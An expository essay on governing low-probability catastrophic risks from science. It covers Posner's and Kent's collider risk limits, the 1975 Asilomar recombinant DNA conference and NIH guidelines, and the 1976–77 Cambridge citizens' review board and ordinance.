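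He then estimated the cost of the end of the world at $600 trillion. He counted six billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000. He took the chance of disaster as 1 in 10 million a year, which was between the estimates of the two safety reviews. The expected loss was therefore $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years, discounted at 3 per cent. On these figures, RHIC had a net value of minus $100 million and Brookhaven should not have run it.

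Parson shows how easily other inputs reverse this result. With Dar and colleagues' bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the expected loss shrinks to $10 million and RHIC is worth running. If the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, it would not have been worth building even if it were perfectly safe, and Posner suspected that the benefits might be close to zero. Posner also valued a life at about a hundredth of the usual American figure, a reduction he applied to any risk below one in a million, for reasons Parson found unpersuasive. More conventional values would multiply the expected loss by between 40 and 100, to at least $20 billion. Parson doubted that anyone would decide such a question by arithmetic, and thought people would choose between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, then find numbers to support their choice.

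A worse fault in the calculation is that Posner treated upper bounds as estimates. If 1 in 10 million is only an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, the true expected loss could be anywhere from zero to $500 million.

Judging each danger separately also poses a problem. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own.

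The Oxford blog Practical Ethics defends taking the risk with a simpler calculation. If switching on the LHC had a one in a billion chance of killing everyone and otherwise improved every human life, the average life would need to become only about one part in a billion better to justify the risk. That is equivalent to about two and a half seconds of an 80-year life.

Kent agreed that benefits matter and that a discovery might one day save many lives. But his comparison with 120 certain deaths already took the benefits into account, since he thought no government would accept those deaths even for RHIC's possible discoveries. He added that a large benefit can make a risk worth taking but cannot make it negligible, and the public had heard only that the risk was negligible.

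### Asteroids, and limits that nobody can meet

Nature already exposes everyone to a small risk of extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, large enough to threaten the human species, has roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of hitting the Earth in any year. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it adds less risk than this. Kent put the threshold at about one in a billion a year, to allow for the chance that some people would survive such an impact. Calogero also started from the asteroid risk but wanted man-made risks to be far smaller than natural ones. He would probably have approved a worthwhile project with a risk below one in a trillion a year.

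| Proposed limit | Highest chance per year of killing everyone | Dar and colleagues' main bound is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
| Calogero | 10⁻¹² | 2,000 |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million |
| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | 20 trillion |

Kent found the asteroid test unconvincing, though he knew thoughtful people who accepted it. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry for killing 10,000 unwilling people a year, even though natural deaths would far outnumber the deaths it caused. People also don't have to accept the danger from asteroids, since they can look for them and try to deflect them, and a danger they ought to be reducing is a poor measure of the risk they should tolerate. Posner applied his method to asteroids too, and concluded that governments should spend more on the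 problem.

The more practical objection to Kent's limits is that nobody could show that an experiment met them, so applying them would stop research and perhaps much of ordinary life. Calogero pointed out that every human action, even breathing, has some non-zero probability of ending the world. Kent replied that he was proposing limits for particular mechanisms of catastrophe, and that critics should name an activity that his limits would wrongly forbid. He said he would reconsider the limits if nobody could apply them consistently, and he accepted that they might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

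Bounds on collider risks can sometimes meet such small limits. The main cosmic-ray bound on a collapse of the vacuum, 2 × 10⁻³⁶ over RHIC's lifetime, meets even the strictest of them. Jaffe and colleagues' supernova bound on strangelets also fell far below 10⁻¹⁵, but only by assuming that iron nuclei at lower energies were an adequate stand-in for RHIC's collisions. Kent thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the strangelet bounds before RHIC ran at full power. The LHC's later history gives his view some support, since Giddings and Mangano considerably strengthened the safety case on black holes before the LHC had collided any particles.

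It is much harder to be sure that the reasoning behind such a tiny figure is sound. In his companion paper, Kent called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe. His concern applies equally to the theoretical arguments the reviewers finally relied on.

A limit on the risk of each project also does not cap the total risk when many people run such projects. Calogero thought his limit of one in a trillion would suit large, expensive experiments but not small ones, such as some in genetic engineering. If each of six billion people took a separate risk of that size every year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 0.6 per cent a year, and humanity could expect to last less than two centuries.

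### Agreeing on a limit beforehand

Kent wanted society to agree broadly on what risk was acceptable before anyone proposed a particular experiment. Researchers would then investigate, well in advance, whether the experiment could meet that standard, and experts with no stake in it would join the debate. Brookhaven, by contrast, asked for its review in 1999, when engineers had finished building the collider, and the physicists it consulted applied their own idea of what was safe enough. Calogero warned that once a laboratory has spent the money, cancelling an experiment is so wasteful that it is hard to do even for good reasons.

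He proposed that one team of experts assess the danger objectively while another seriously tried to prove the experiment dangerous. Posner wanted Congress to create a federal board that could forbid a project if it posed an undue risk to human survival. He complained that the RHIC reviewers had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta replied that, as far as he knew, the two experimenters among them had never worked in the same collaboration, and the two theorists had not written a paper together before the review. He added that physicists enjoy finding fault with each other's work. His reply shows that the reviewers were independent of each other, but it doesn't address Posner's concern about their interest in the project.

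Competent people with no stake are hard to find, because the people who know most about an experiment are often the ones who most want to see its results. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), suggests that even where nobody can calculate the risk, judges could examine the assessors' conflicts of interest, the pressures from their institutions and how far their safety case rests on untested assumptions. A court could do this without first agreeing on a number. Kent doubted that people would ever fully agree on one, and hoped instead that a range of carefully argued opinions would be published.

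## The case for letting scientists decide: Asilomar, 1975

The biologists who first joined genes from different organisms are the best example for the view that scientists can be trusted with such decisions. They examined the dangers at a much earlier stage than Brookhaven did with its collider. They raised the alarm themselves, when few laboratories could do the work, and postponed some of their own experiments before any authority asked them to.

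### Foreign genes in a gut bacterium

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy separately from the main chromosome. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the typical experiment, in which a biologist cuts open a plasmid with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends. DNA from another organism, cut in the same way, sticks to those ends, and a second enzyme seals the joints. The biologist then returns the enlarged ring to a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA along with its own each time it divides. A single *E. coli* can have 100 billion descendants within a day.

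Berg's laboratory at Stanford first joined DNA by a method that needed six enzymes, which probably no other laboratory had. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Science History Institute podcast made for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, recounts how Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz reduced the number to two. By 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* had copied the result. Cohen's laboratory then did the same with a frog gene.

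*E. coli* worried people because it lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might therefore pass from a laboratory strain to a dangerous one. Genes from a tumour virus might pass the same way and spread cancer. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, the monkey virus in Berg's planned experiment, and biologists who reviewed the evidence in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancers. This was only partly reassuring, because those people had been exposed to the virus itself, not to its genes multiplying inside a gut bacterium.

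Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, records some stranger fears. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, pointed out that *E. coli* able to digest cellulose would destroy the roughage in people's diets and might cause more bowel cancer. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, considered the genes that let some bacteria take nitrogen from the air, which might upset the chemical cycles on which life depends if they were put into other species. He thought such a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant to him by comparison. This was the closest the biologists came to the physicists' problem of weighing a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and Campbell did so without figures.

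### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

Berg was outraged when Robert Pollack telephoned in 1971 to object to the SV40 experiment. He then asked colleagues, lawyers and philosophers what they thought, and couldn't convince himself that the risk was zero. In an interview replayed by the Science History Institute, he said that he would have taken the risk if he had been the only one exposed. He stopped because he doubted whether it was his "prerogative" to decide for the people around him.

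In June 1973 Boyer described his work with Cohen at a conference in New Hampshire. Two young researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Academy chose Berg to lead it. Meanwhile other laboratories were asking Cohen for his plasmid. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked".

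The committee published its letter as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Its eleven signatories, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, promised to observe the pause they asked of everyone else. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. They also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee, test the hazards and write guidelines.

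The letter had no legal force, yet Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone obeyed it. Grace's source is Berg himself, and no one was inspecting laboratories, so it is safest to conclude only that no breach came to light. The field was small enough for social pressure to work, and the committee had kept its list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it.

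### Three and a half days in a chapel

When the biologists met in February 1975, they agreed on very little. A working group on plasmids presented a long scheme of hazard classes. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. According to Fredrickson, the members sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Most of the people at Asilomar knew much less about how diseases spread than about joining genes, which they understood better than anyone.

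Watson had changed his mind and wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. At the other extreme, Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign his working group's report because he wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers of the foreign DNA.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged his colleagues to design weakened bacteria and viruses for the work, so that an escape would do no harm. One group stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. Cohen was less impressed and compared waiting for such organisms to waiting for the Messiah.

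On the last evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that how much risk to accept was an ethical judgement, and that they were not competent to balance risks and benefits for society. Roger Dworkin explained how an injured person might sue them and their universities. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but they won easily when Brenner asked for one the next morning. Only four or five people opposed the final text, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen said later that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak.

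### Guessed hazards and graded barriers

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on one principle, that containment should increase with the suspected danger.

| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
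| Low risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate risk | Putting genes from animal viruses, or unsorted DNA from mammals and birds, into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened host organisms |
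| High risk | Making organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened hosts |
| Deferred | Using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins; growing more than 10 litres of a culture that makes a harmful product | None thought sufficient |

Berg and colleagues ranked experiments by plausible reasoning. For example, they put mammal DNA above frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Nobody calculated a probability for any row, and the group said the first estimates were "intuitive" because they did not know how likely the dangers were.

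A ranking like this can be used to direct the strictest precautions to the worst hazards even if nobody knows how large any of them is, but it cannot show that the remaining risk is tolerable. The biologists could not offer even a weak upper bound on the risk, so they fell well short of the standard Kent later proposed for colliders. They could, however, start with the experiments that looked safest and learn from them, which was not possible with a single bomb test.

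The NIH spent sixteen months turning the statement into detailed guidelines and held a public hearing during that time. It released the guidelines on 23 June 1976 and described them as stricter than the Asilomar rules (NIH, 1976). The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, and assigned each permitted experiment with *E. coli* a level of each. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, with suitable plasmids or viruses. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than one in 100 million of the altered organisms or their foreign genes would survive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 required the same result in animals or people.

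The one in 100 million figure limits how often an escaped organism may survive. It doesn't set a tolerable probability of an epidemic, which also depends on how likely a survivor would be to start one. By January 1977 the NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system. According to Grace, the weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their makers had believed.

The guidelines forbade more than the Asilomar statement had. Researchers could not release any altered organism on purpose, make plant diseases more virulent, or give microbes a resistance that would compromise a useful drug. Singer conceded that the best containment might well hold the forbidden organisms, but thought the possible harm too great if it failed. The severity of the harm was therefore enough to rule out these experiments, however unlikely it was. Researchers had to start all other experiments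 at high containment and could lower it only when they had substantial evidence.

At first the rules applied only to research that the NIH funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the scientists they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies did not have to follow the rules, but Grace reports that they did so more carefully than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons of their own to avoid an accident.

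### What the defenders claim

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH's advisory committee, defends the scientists in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that it was prudent to stop and think, because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, while the dangers of working with infectious microbes and tumour viruses were well known. He adds that scientists who volunteer bad news earn trust, and contrasts them with officials who gave over-optimistic assurances about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic. Brookhaven's press release about "no chance" of disaster would make another contrast.

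The scientists also moved quickly, going from the first public warning to a worldwide pause in about a year and to interim rules seven months after that. Members of Congress drafted several bills to govern the research, but the NIH guidelines remained the only federal rules written specifically for it. Because the guidelines were not a statute, the NIH could change them as evidence came in.

This flexibility was slower to appear than the defenders suggest. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Walters blames pressure from politicians and the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the committee had become "ponderous". Walters puts the total delay to the science at two or three years at most. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, thought the restrictions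 also hampered the research that could have measured the danger.

### Why the rules came down

Much of the early evidence concerned *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories since the 1920s and that rarely settles in a healthy human gut. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments suggesting that it seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group had also considered this point, but the conference moved too fast for anyone to absorb it. Specialists did not conclude until a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that K-12 posed no serious risk of becoming an epidemic germ.

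NIH scientists also tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. Inside a maximum-containment laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Using polyoma was a sensible solution to Fredrickson's problem, because an escape would have threatened mice rather than people.

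Basic research also helped. In 1977 biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that a cell must cut out of its working copy of the gene before making a protein. Bacteria cannot normally do this, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to produce something harmful in them than people at Asilomar had feared. Biologists later learned that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time.

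Meanwhile, laboratories made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without a serious accident. The NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, objected that the few risk experiments the NIH funded had left some core questions unresolved. A clean record doesn't answer him completely, because it can only show that the risk is below some level.

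### Success against a danger that was not there

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to know whether precautions against a novel risk tend to succeed. She found that Asilomar achieved its immediate aims. Scientists kept to the pause, agreed on rules and followed them. Laboratories also became safer in general. Before then, experienced microbiologists had been horrified to see biochemists pour gallons of live culture down the drain.

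Asilomar cannot be credited with preventing a disaster, because there turned out to be almost no danger. Scientists still disagree about whether the biologists should have known this in 1975. But the lack of danger does not make their caution a mistake, since someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want protection from it.

It is harder to know whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that new precautions halve the rate. The precautions would remove half the harm if each escape caused a stomach upset, but would delay disaster by only about a month if the first escape destroyed civilisation. Graded containment therefore suits accidents that people can survive and learn from. It would have to work almost perfectly against an organism that could end civilisation, and nobody at Asilomar could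 show that it would.

Grace also doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on strong suspicion alone. Several of them admitted that people tended to see danger in everyone's experiments but their own. Pollack thought he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Money was also involved. A few weeks before the conference, Berg learned that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. He was furious because it could make the meeting look self-serving. Critics outside the field saw such conflicts of interest as a reason not to let scientists decide alone.

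### Fifty years on

The participants still disagreed at the fiftieth anniversary. In the Science History Institute's account, Boyer thinks that "we all perhaps overreacted somewhat", and Cohen says that the recommendations came "out of thin air". Capron compares them to the early months of a pandemic, when people wiped down their groceries because they did not yet know how the disease spread. His comparison is a fair defense of the 1974 decision, but a weaker defense of rules that stayed almost unchanged until the end of 1978.

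The historian Matthew Cobb has a different complaint, that admirers wrongly remember the 1975 meeting as a great debate about ethics. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg defended this by saying that time was short and those uses were still speculative. In February 2025 about 300 people, including specialists in ethics and policy, met at the same conference centre for an anniversary meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar. This time the programme included biological weapons.

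They also discussed mirror life, on which a group of scientists had recently urged more restraint than anyone at Asilomar. Every known organism builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Science* in December 2024, 38 researchers warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that most of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then spread irreversibly and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They advised against making one without compelling evidence that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and said funders should refuse to pay for the attempt. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the project.

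The biologists of 1975 trusted sealed rooms and weakened hosts to make most experiments acceptable. "Confronting risks of mirror life" argued that such barriers were too vulnerable to error and misuse, and placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. It also came much earlier in the research, when building a mirror bacterium was expected to take at least another decade. The paper shows that some scientists will advise against a whole line of research, which Grace had doubted. But they were giving up less than biologists would have under a ban on recombinant DNA in 1975, because nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium and researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

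## The case for letting the public decide: Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1977

The altered bacteria discussed at Asilomar might have infected people who had never heard of the meeting and had no say in who attended it. Senator Edward Kennedy, who according to Time opened hearings on the subject two months later, objected that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes him to argue that Asilomar is a poor model for governing newer genetic techniques.

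In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stopped the more hazardous recombinant DNA work in the city. During the halt, a board of residents, none of them research biologists, considered whether the work was safe enough to allow.

### Judges in their own cause

Paul Berg took suggestions for whom to invite to Asilomar, but he decided the final list. *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978), by the lawyer who warned the biologists there about lawsuits, puts the ratio of scientists to policy experts at about 35 to one. When audience members asked about public policy, the chair ignored them or told them to wait until the third evening. Speakers did repeatedly make one policy point, that outsiders must not take control.

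On the last morning the participants received a 2,500-word statement at 8:30, began discussing it at 9:00 and had to finish by noon. Amendments came so fast that Dworkin struggled to write them down. He compared the meeting to a colonial New England town, where the leading men made proposals and won the agreement of neighbours who had to go on living beside them. He did not think the organisers had behaved badly, since they had halted their own research and let reporters watch. But he doubted that the meeting had worked as an institution, because experts in biology had settled a social question while considering little beyond biology, lawsuits and the threat of outside control.

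The most vocal opponents stayed away. Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists founded in 1969, instead sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The group wrote that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". Fredrickson records that the participants received copies on the third day but never formally discussed the letter.

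Dworkin calls the group's absence a boycott, but Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that the organisers invited one member, the Harvard microbiologist Jonathan Beckwith, who could not come. Beckwith suggested a younger colleague from the group, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists. Another critic, Jonathan King of MIT, said he had never received an invitation, although Berg believed that he had.

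Critics also objected that Asilomar's agenda left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". The historian Susan Wright thinks the organisers had to leave out the larger questions. In a message quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, she describes the conference as a political event designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls.

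The narrow agenda can be defended on practical grounds. One of the four lawyers recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that participants at a later reunion agreed the meeting had succeeded only because it kept to safety. This is plausible, since the group had barely agreed on safety by lunchtime on the last day. But *CRISPR Democracy* points out that the scientists never considered the deliberate release of altered organisms, and traces the long international fight over genetically modified crops partly to that omission.

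The same complaint applied to the NIH, whose guidelines followed the Asilomar statement. Park and Thacher (1977) objected in *Dealing With Experts*, a Science for the People article, that most members of the panel that wrote the guidelines were already using the technique or planning to. They also thought that an agency could not both fund research and police it, citing the Atomic Energy Commission's failure to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) concluded that "those at risk must be involved in making the choice".

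### Organisms that nobody could recall

Some eminent scientists thought the biologists had also misjudged the danger. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA, wrote to *Science* in June 1976. He argued that people can stop splitting the atom or using aerosol sprays, "but you cannot recall a new form of life". He asked whether anyone had the right to interfere irreversibly with millions of years of evolution to satisfy the ambition and curiosity of a few scientists.

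Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, had been one of the more cautious scientists at Asilomar. He suspected that a natural barrier largely prevents bacteria from exchanging genes with plants and animals. If so, breaching it might affect evolution in ways that no safety test on a laboratory strain would reveal.

George Wald, a Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize for his work on vision, also warned that biologists were about to move whole proteins between unrelated species overnight. A new protein normally evolves over millions of years, along with everything around it. He argued that a mistake could be permanent because the resulting organisms would reproduce.

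A mistake would be worse if the organism spread permanently, but no more likely. Later findings that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature, weakened these warnings, but the question was still open when the three men gave them. The possibility of permanent spread strengthened the case for consulting outsiders, because a laboratory can limit an ordinary infection risk to workers who have agreed to it, but can't do that with an organism that spreads.

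### Harvard's laboratory and the mayor

The first big public argument was at the University of Michigan in early 1976, after Wright and other faculty members challenged plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory. The university held a two-day forum, and according to Park and Thacher, more than 600 people attended throughout. Two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously.

Harvard wanted a laboratory at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Barbara Ackerman, a Cambridge city councillor, attended a quiet meeting the university had called about the plan. On 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover.

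Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing. He had feuded with Harvard for years and once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, he warned of a creation that "slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". According to Park and Thacher, the issue also caught on because Harvard and MIT had been expanding into working-class neighbourhoods, and many residents saw the laboratory as one more decision the universities had made for them.

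The hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Hundreds of people came, and high-school students sang "This Land Is Your Land". The molecular biologist Walter Gilbert remembered a city official dressed as the American flag. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* lists King, Wald and the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard as the leading critics. Science for the People complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard had chosen the speakers on both sides.

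On 7 July, after a second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" pause on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, and later extended it by three months. Science for the People objected that the supposedly safer experiments could continue at both universities. The NIH had ranked experiments partly by how "high" or "low" the source of the DNA was, but nobody had measured whether this matched the actual danger. If the ranking was wrong, the council had stopped the experiments with the strictest containment while allowing others to continue with almost no containment.

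The public argument that autumn was uneven. Scientists set up counters in the street and showed councillors around their laboratories. Supporters and opponents ran rival booths at a market in Kendall Square. A residents' committee said in a letter to the local paper that a nuclear accident would at least kill people quickly, whereas death from a DNA experiment might be "lingering and painful".

### The residents' board

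The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his report for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had not appointed a mix of people from both sides and neutral members because he expected the partisans to hold to their positions and spend their time trying to win over the others. He also decided against a panel of scientists. The issue had come to the city because scientists disagreed, he wrote, and it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who were undecided or had no stake in the outcome.

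Sullivan chose Cambridge residents "from different walks of life". They included:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Mary Nicoloro, who was active in a neighbourhood association
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
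- John Brusch, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher who later wrote a history of the controversy

The city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, was the ninth member and the original chair. He gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left four men and four women to decide, with Hayes as chair. The board was lay in that no member did this kind of research, but it had medical knowledge that many of the molecular biologists at Asilomar lacked.

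Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval and ask the universities for their laboratory plans and safety committee reports. Over more than four months it heard roughly 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, leading advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. On 23 November scientists from both sides debated the hazards before the board. The members then deliberated for about 25 hours.

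The members could not check the biology themselves, so they asked what kind of evidence supported each claim. Krimsky, in comments printed with Park and Thacher's article, wrote that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory, or long extrapolation from a few results rather than on hard data. Some members also doubted that a test done under ideal conditions showed what would happen in a working laboratory. People can ask good questions like these without a degree in biology. Ephraim Anderson had put a question of this kind to the plasmid group at Asilomar.

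The board's report is dated 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January. The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research with extra safeguards. It also wanted the federal government to extend the NIH rules to industry, pay for health monitoring and keep a national register of laboratory workers, because an illness might take years to appear. The board wrote that decisions about such research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment", and that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify a risk to the public unless informed citizens were willing to accept it.

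Dalton reported that night's reactions in *DNA, Eventually*. Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, was also impressed. Vellucci wanted to extend the pause by 90 days but had to settle for 30.

### What the city required

On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance adopted the NIH guidelines and went further in several respects.

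| Subject | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH funding | Everyone doing such work in the city, including companies |
| Weakened bacteria in P3 laboratories | Ordinary laboratory strain acceptable for some experiments | At least EK2, the NIH's middle grade of biological containment, for every experiment |
| Most hazardous work | Allowed in P4 laboratories | No experiment that called for more than P3 with EK2 |
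| Oversight | A biohazards committee at each institution | The same, with technicians and a city-approved resident among its members, plus a city committee that reviewed every proposal |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure of the laboratory |

Laboratories also had to write a safety manual, train all their staff, test altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, report unusual illnesses and keep out rats and insects. They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. If the NIH later relaxed its rules for an experiment, the city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

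Supporters and reporters disagreed about how much stricter the board's requirements were than the NIH's. Park and Thacher thought them "significantly stricter", while *Testing 'God's Law'* describes them as only slightly so. The main technical addition was the EK2 rule. Meselson thought it would make P3 laboratories safe enough for P4 experiments, while Hayes described it as an extra precaution in case the NIH moved some experiments down from P4. The legal changes were larger than the technical ones. An NIH funding condition had become a law that applied to companies, and outsiders could inspect the laboratories.

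Vellucci voted for the ordinance only after his amendment for a complete ban had failed, and he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Ackerman replied to Vellucci that the city could not stop the research, because scientists who couldn't do it in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

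### Whether residents had judged the risk

Krimsky called the board a "singularly important counter-example" to the belief that ordinary citizens cannot follow a technical dispute and reach a sensible decision. He served on the board himself, so the approval of both Wald and Meselson is better evidence. The board's decision was also more moderate than the politics around it. A board chosen to please the mayor might have banned the work, and one that deferred to Harvard would have had little reason to add the EK2 rule.

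One may object that the residents depended on the same experts they were supposed to check. By Hayes's account, the board took its extra safeguards from other groups' reports and the EK2 rule from a University of Michigan study. But juries also rely on forensic tests done by others, and the board showed its independence by choosing between experts who disagreed. This suggests a limit to the method, since the board needed scientists willing to oppose their colleagues in public. Park and Thacher acknowledged that Cambridge had unusually many such scientists, as well as a city manager who chose the board's members well, and they doubted that other cities could count on either.

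The board also did not estimate the risk or say what probability would be tolerable. Like the biologists at Asilomar, it ranked precautions by judgement. As with the Asilomar rules, the danger proved too slight to test the extra safeguards.

A stronger criticism is that eight residents could not accept the risk on behalf of everyone else, any more than 150 biologists could, because an epidemic that began in Cambridge would have spread beyond the city. But the city's extra rules required more safety than the national rules did, so they put nobody outside Cambridge in additional danger, even if they delayed some benefits. Only the city's permission to proceed could endanger outsiders, and the NIH already allowed the same work.

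Scientists worried more about a patchwork of local laws. In an April 1977 letter to Kennedy, the genetics department at Stanford University School of Medicine (1977) warned that if every locality reopened the debate, researchers would never know what they had to do to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine, Maxine Singer argued throughout that only national standards could balance safety against progress. Some academics and drug companies who had opposed any legal controls began to favour a federal law because it might override the rules of cities like Cambridge. Kennedy's bill would have let communities set stricter rules, but Congress did not pass it.

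The city's intervention did some harm. The pauses lasted seven months in all. Harvard lost little, because its P3 laboratory would not have been ready before May, but MIT had some ready to use. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* reports that the biologist Thomas Maniatis left Harvard for Cold Spring Harbor in New York, and that Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. The harm did not last, as Biogen later opened laboratories in Cambridge, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology with the ordinance still in force. *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory* (Chira, 1978) reports that the city's committee inspected Harvard's finished $600,000 laboratory in October 1978. Nearly four decades later, the committee's successor was overseeing as many as two dozen gene-editing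 experiments, according to Cambridge Day.
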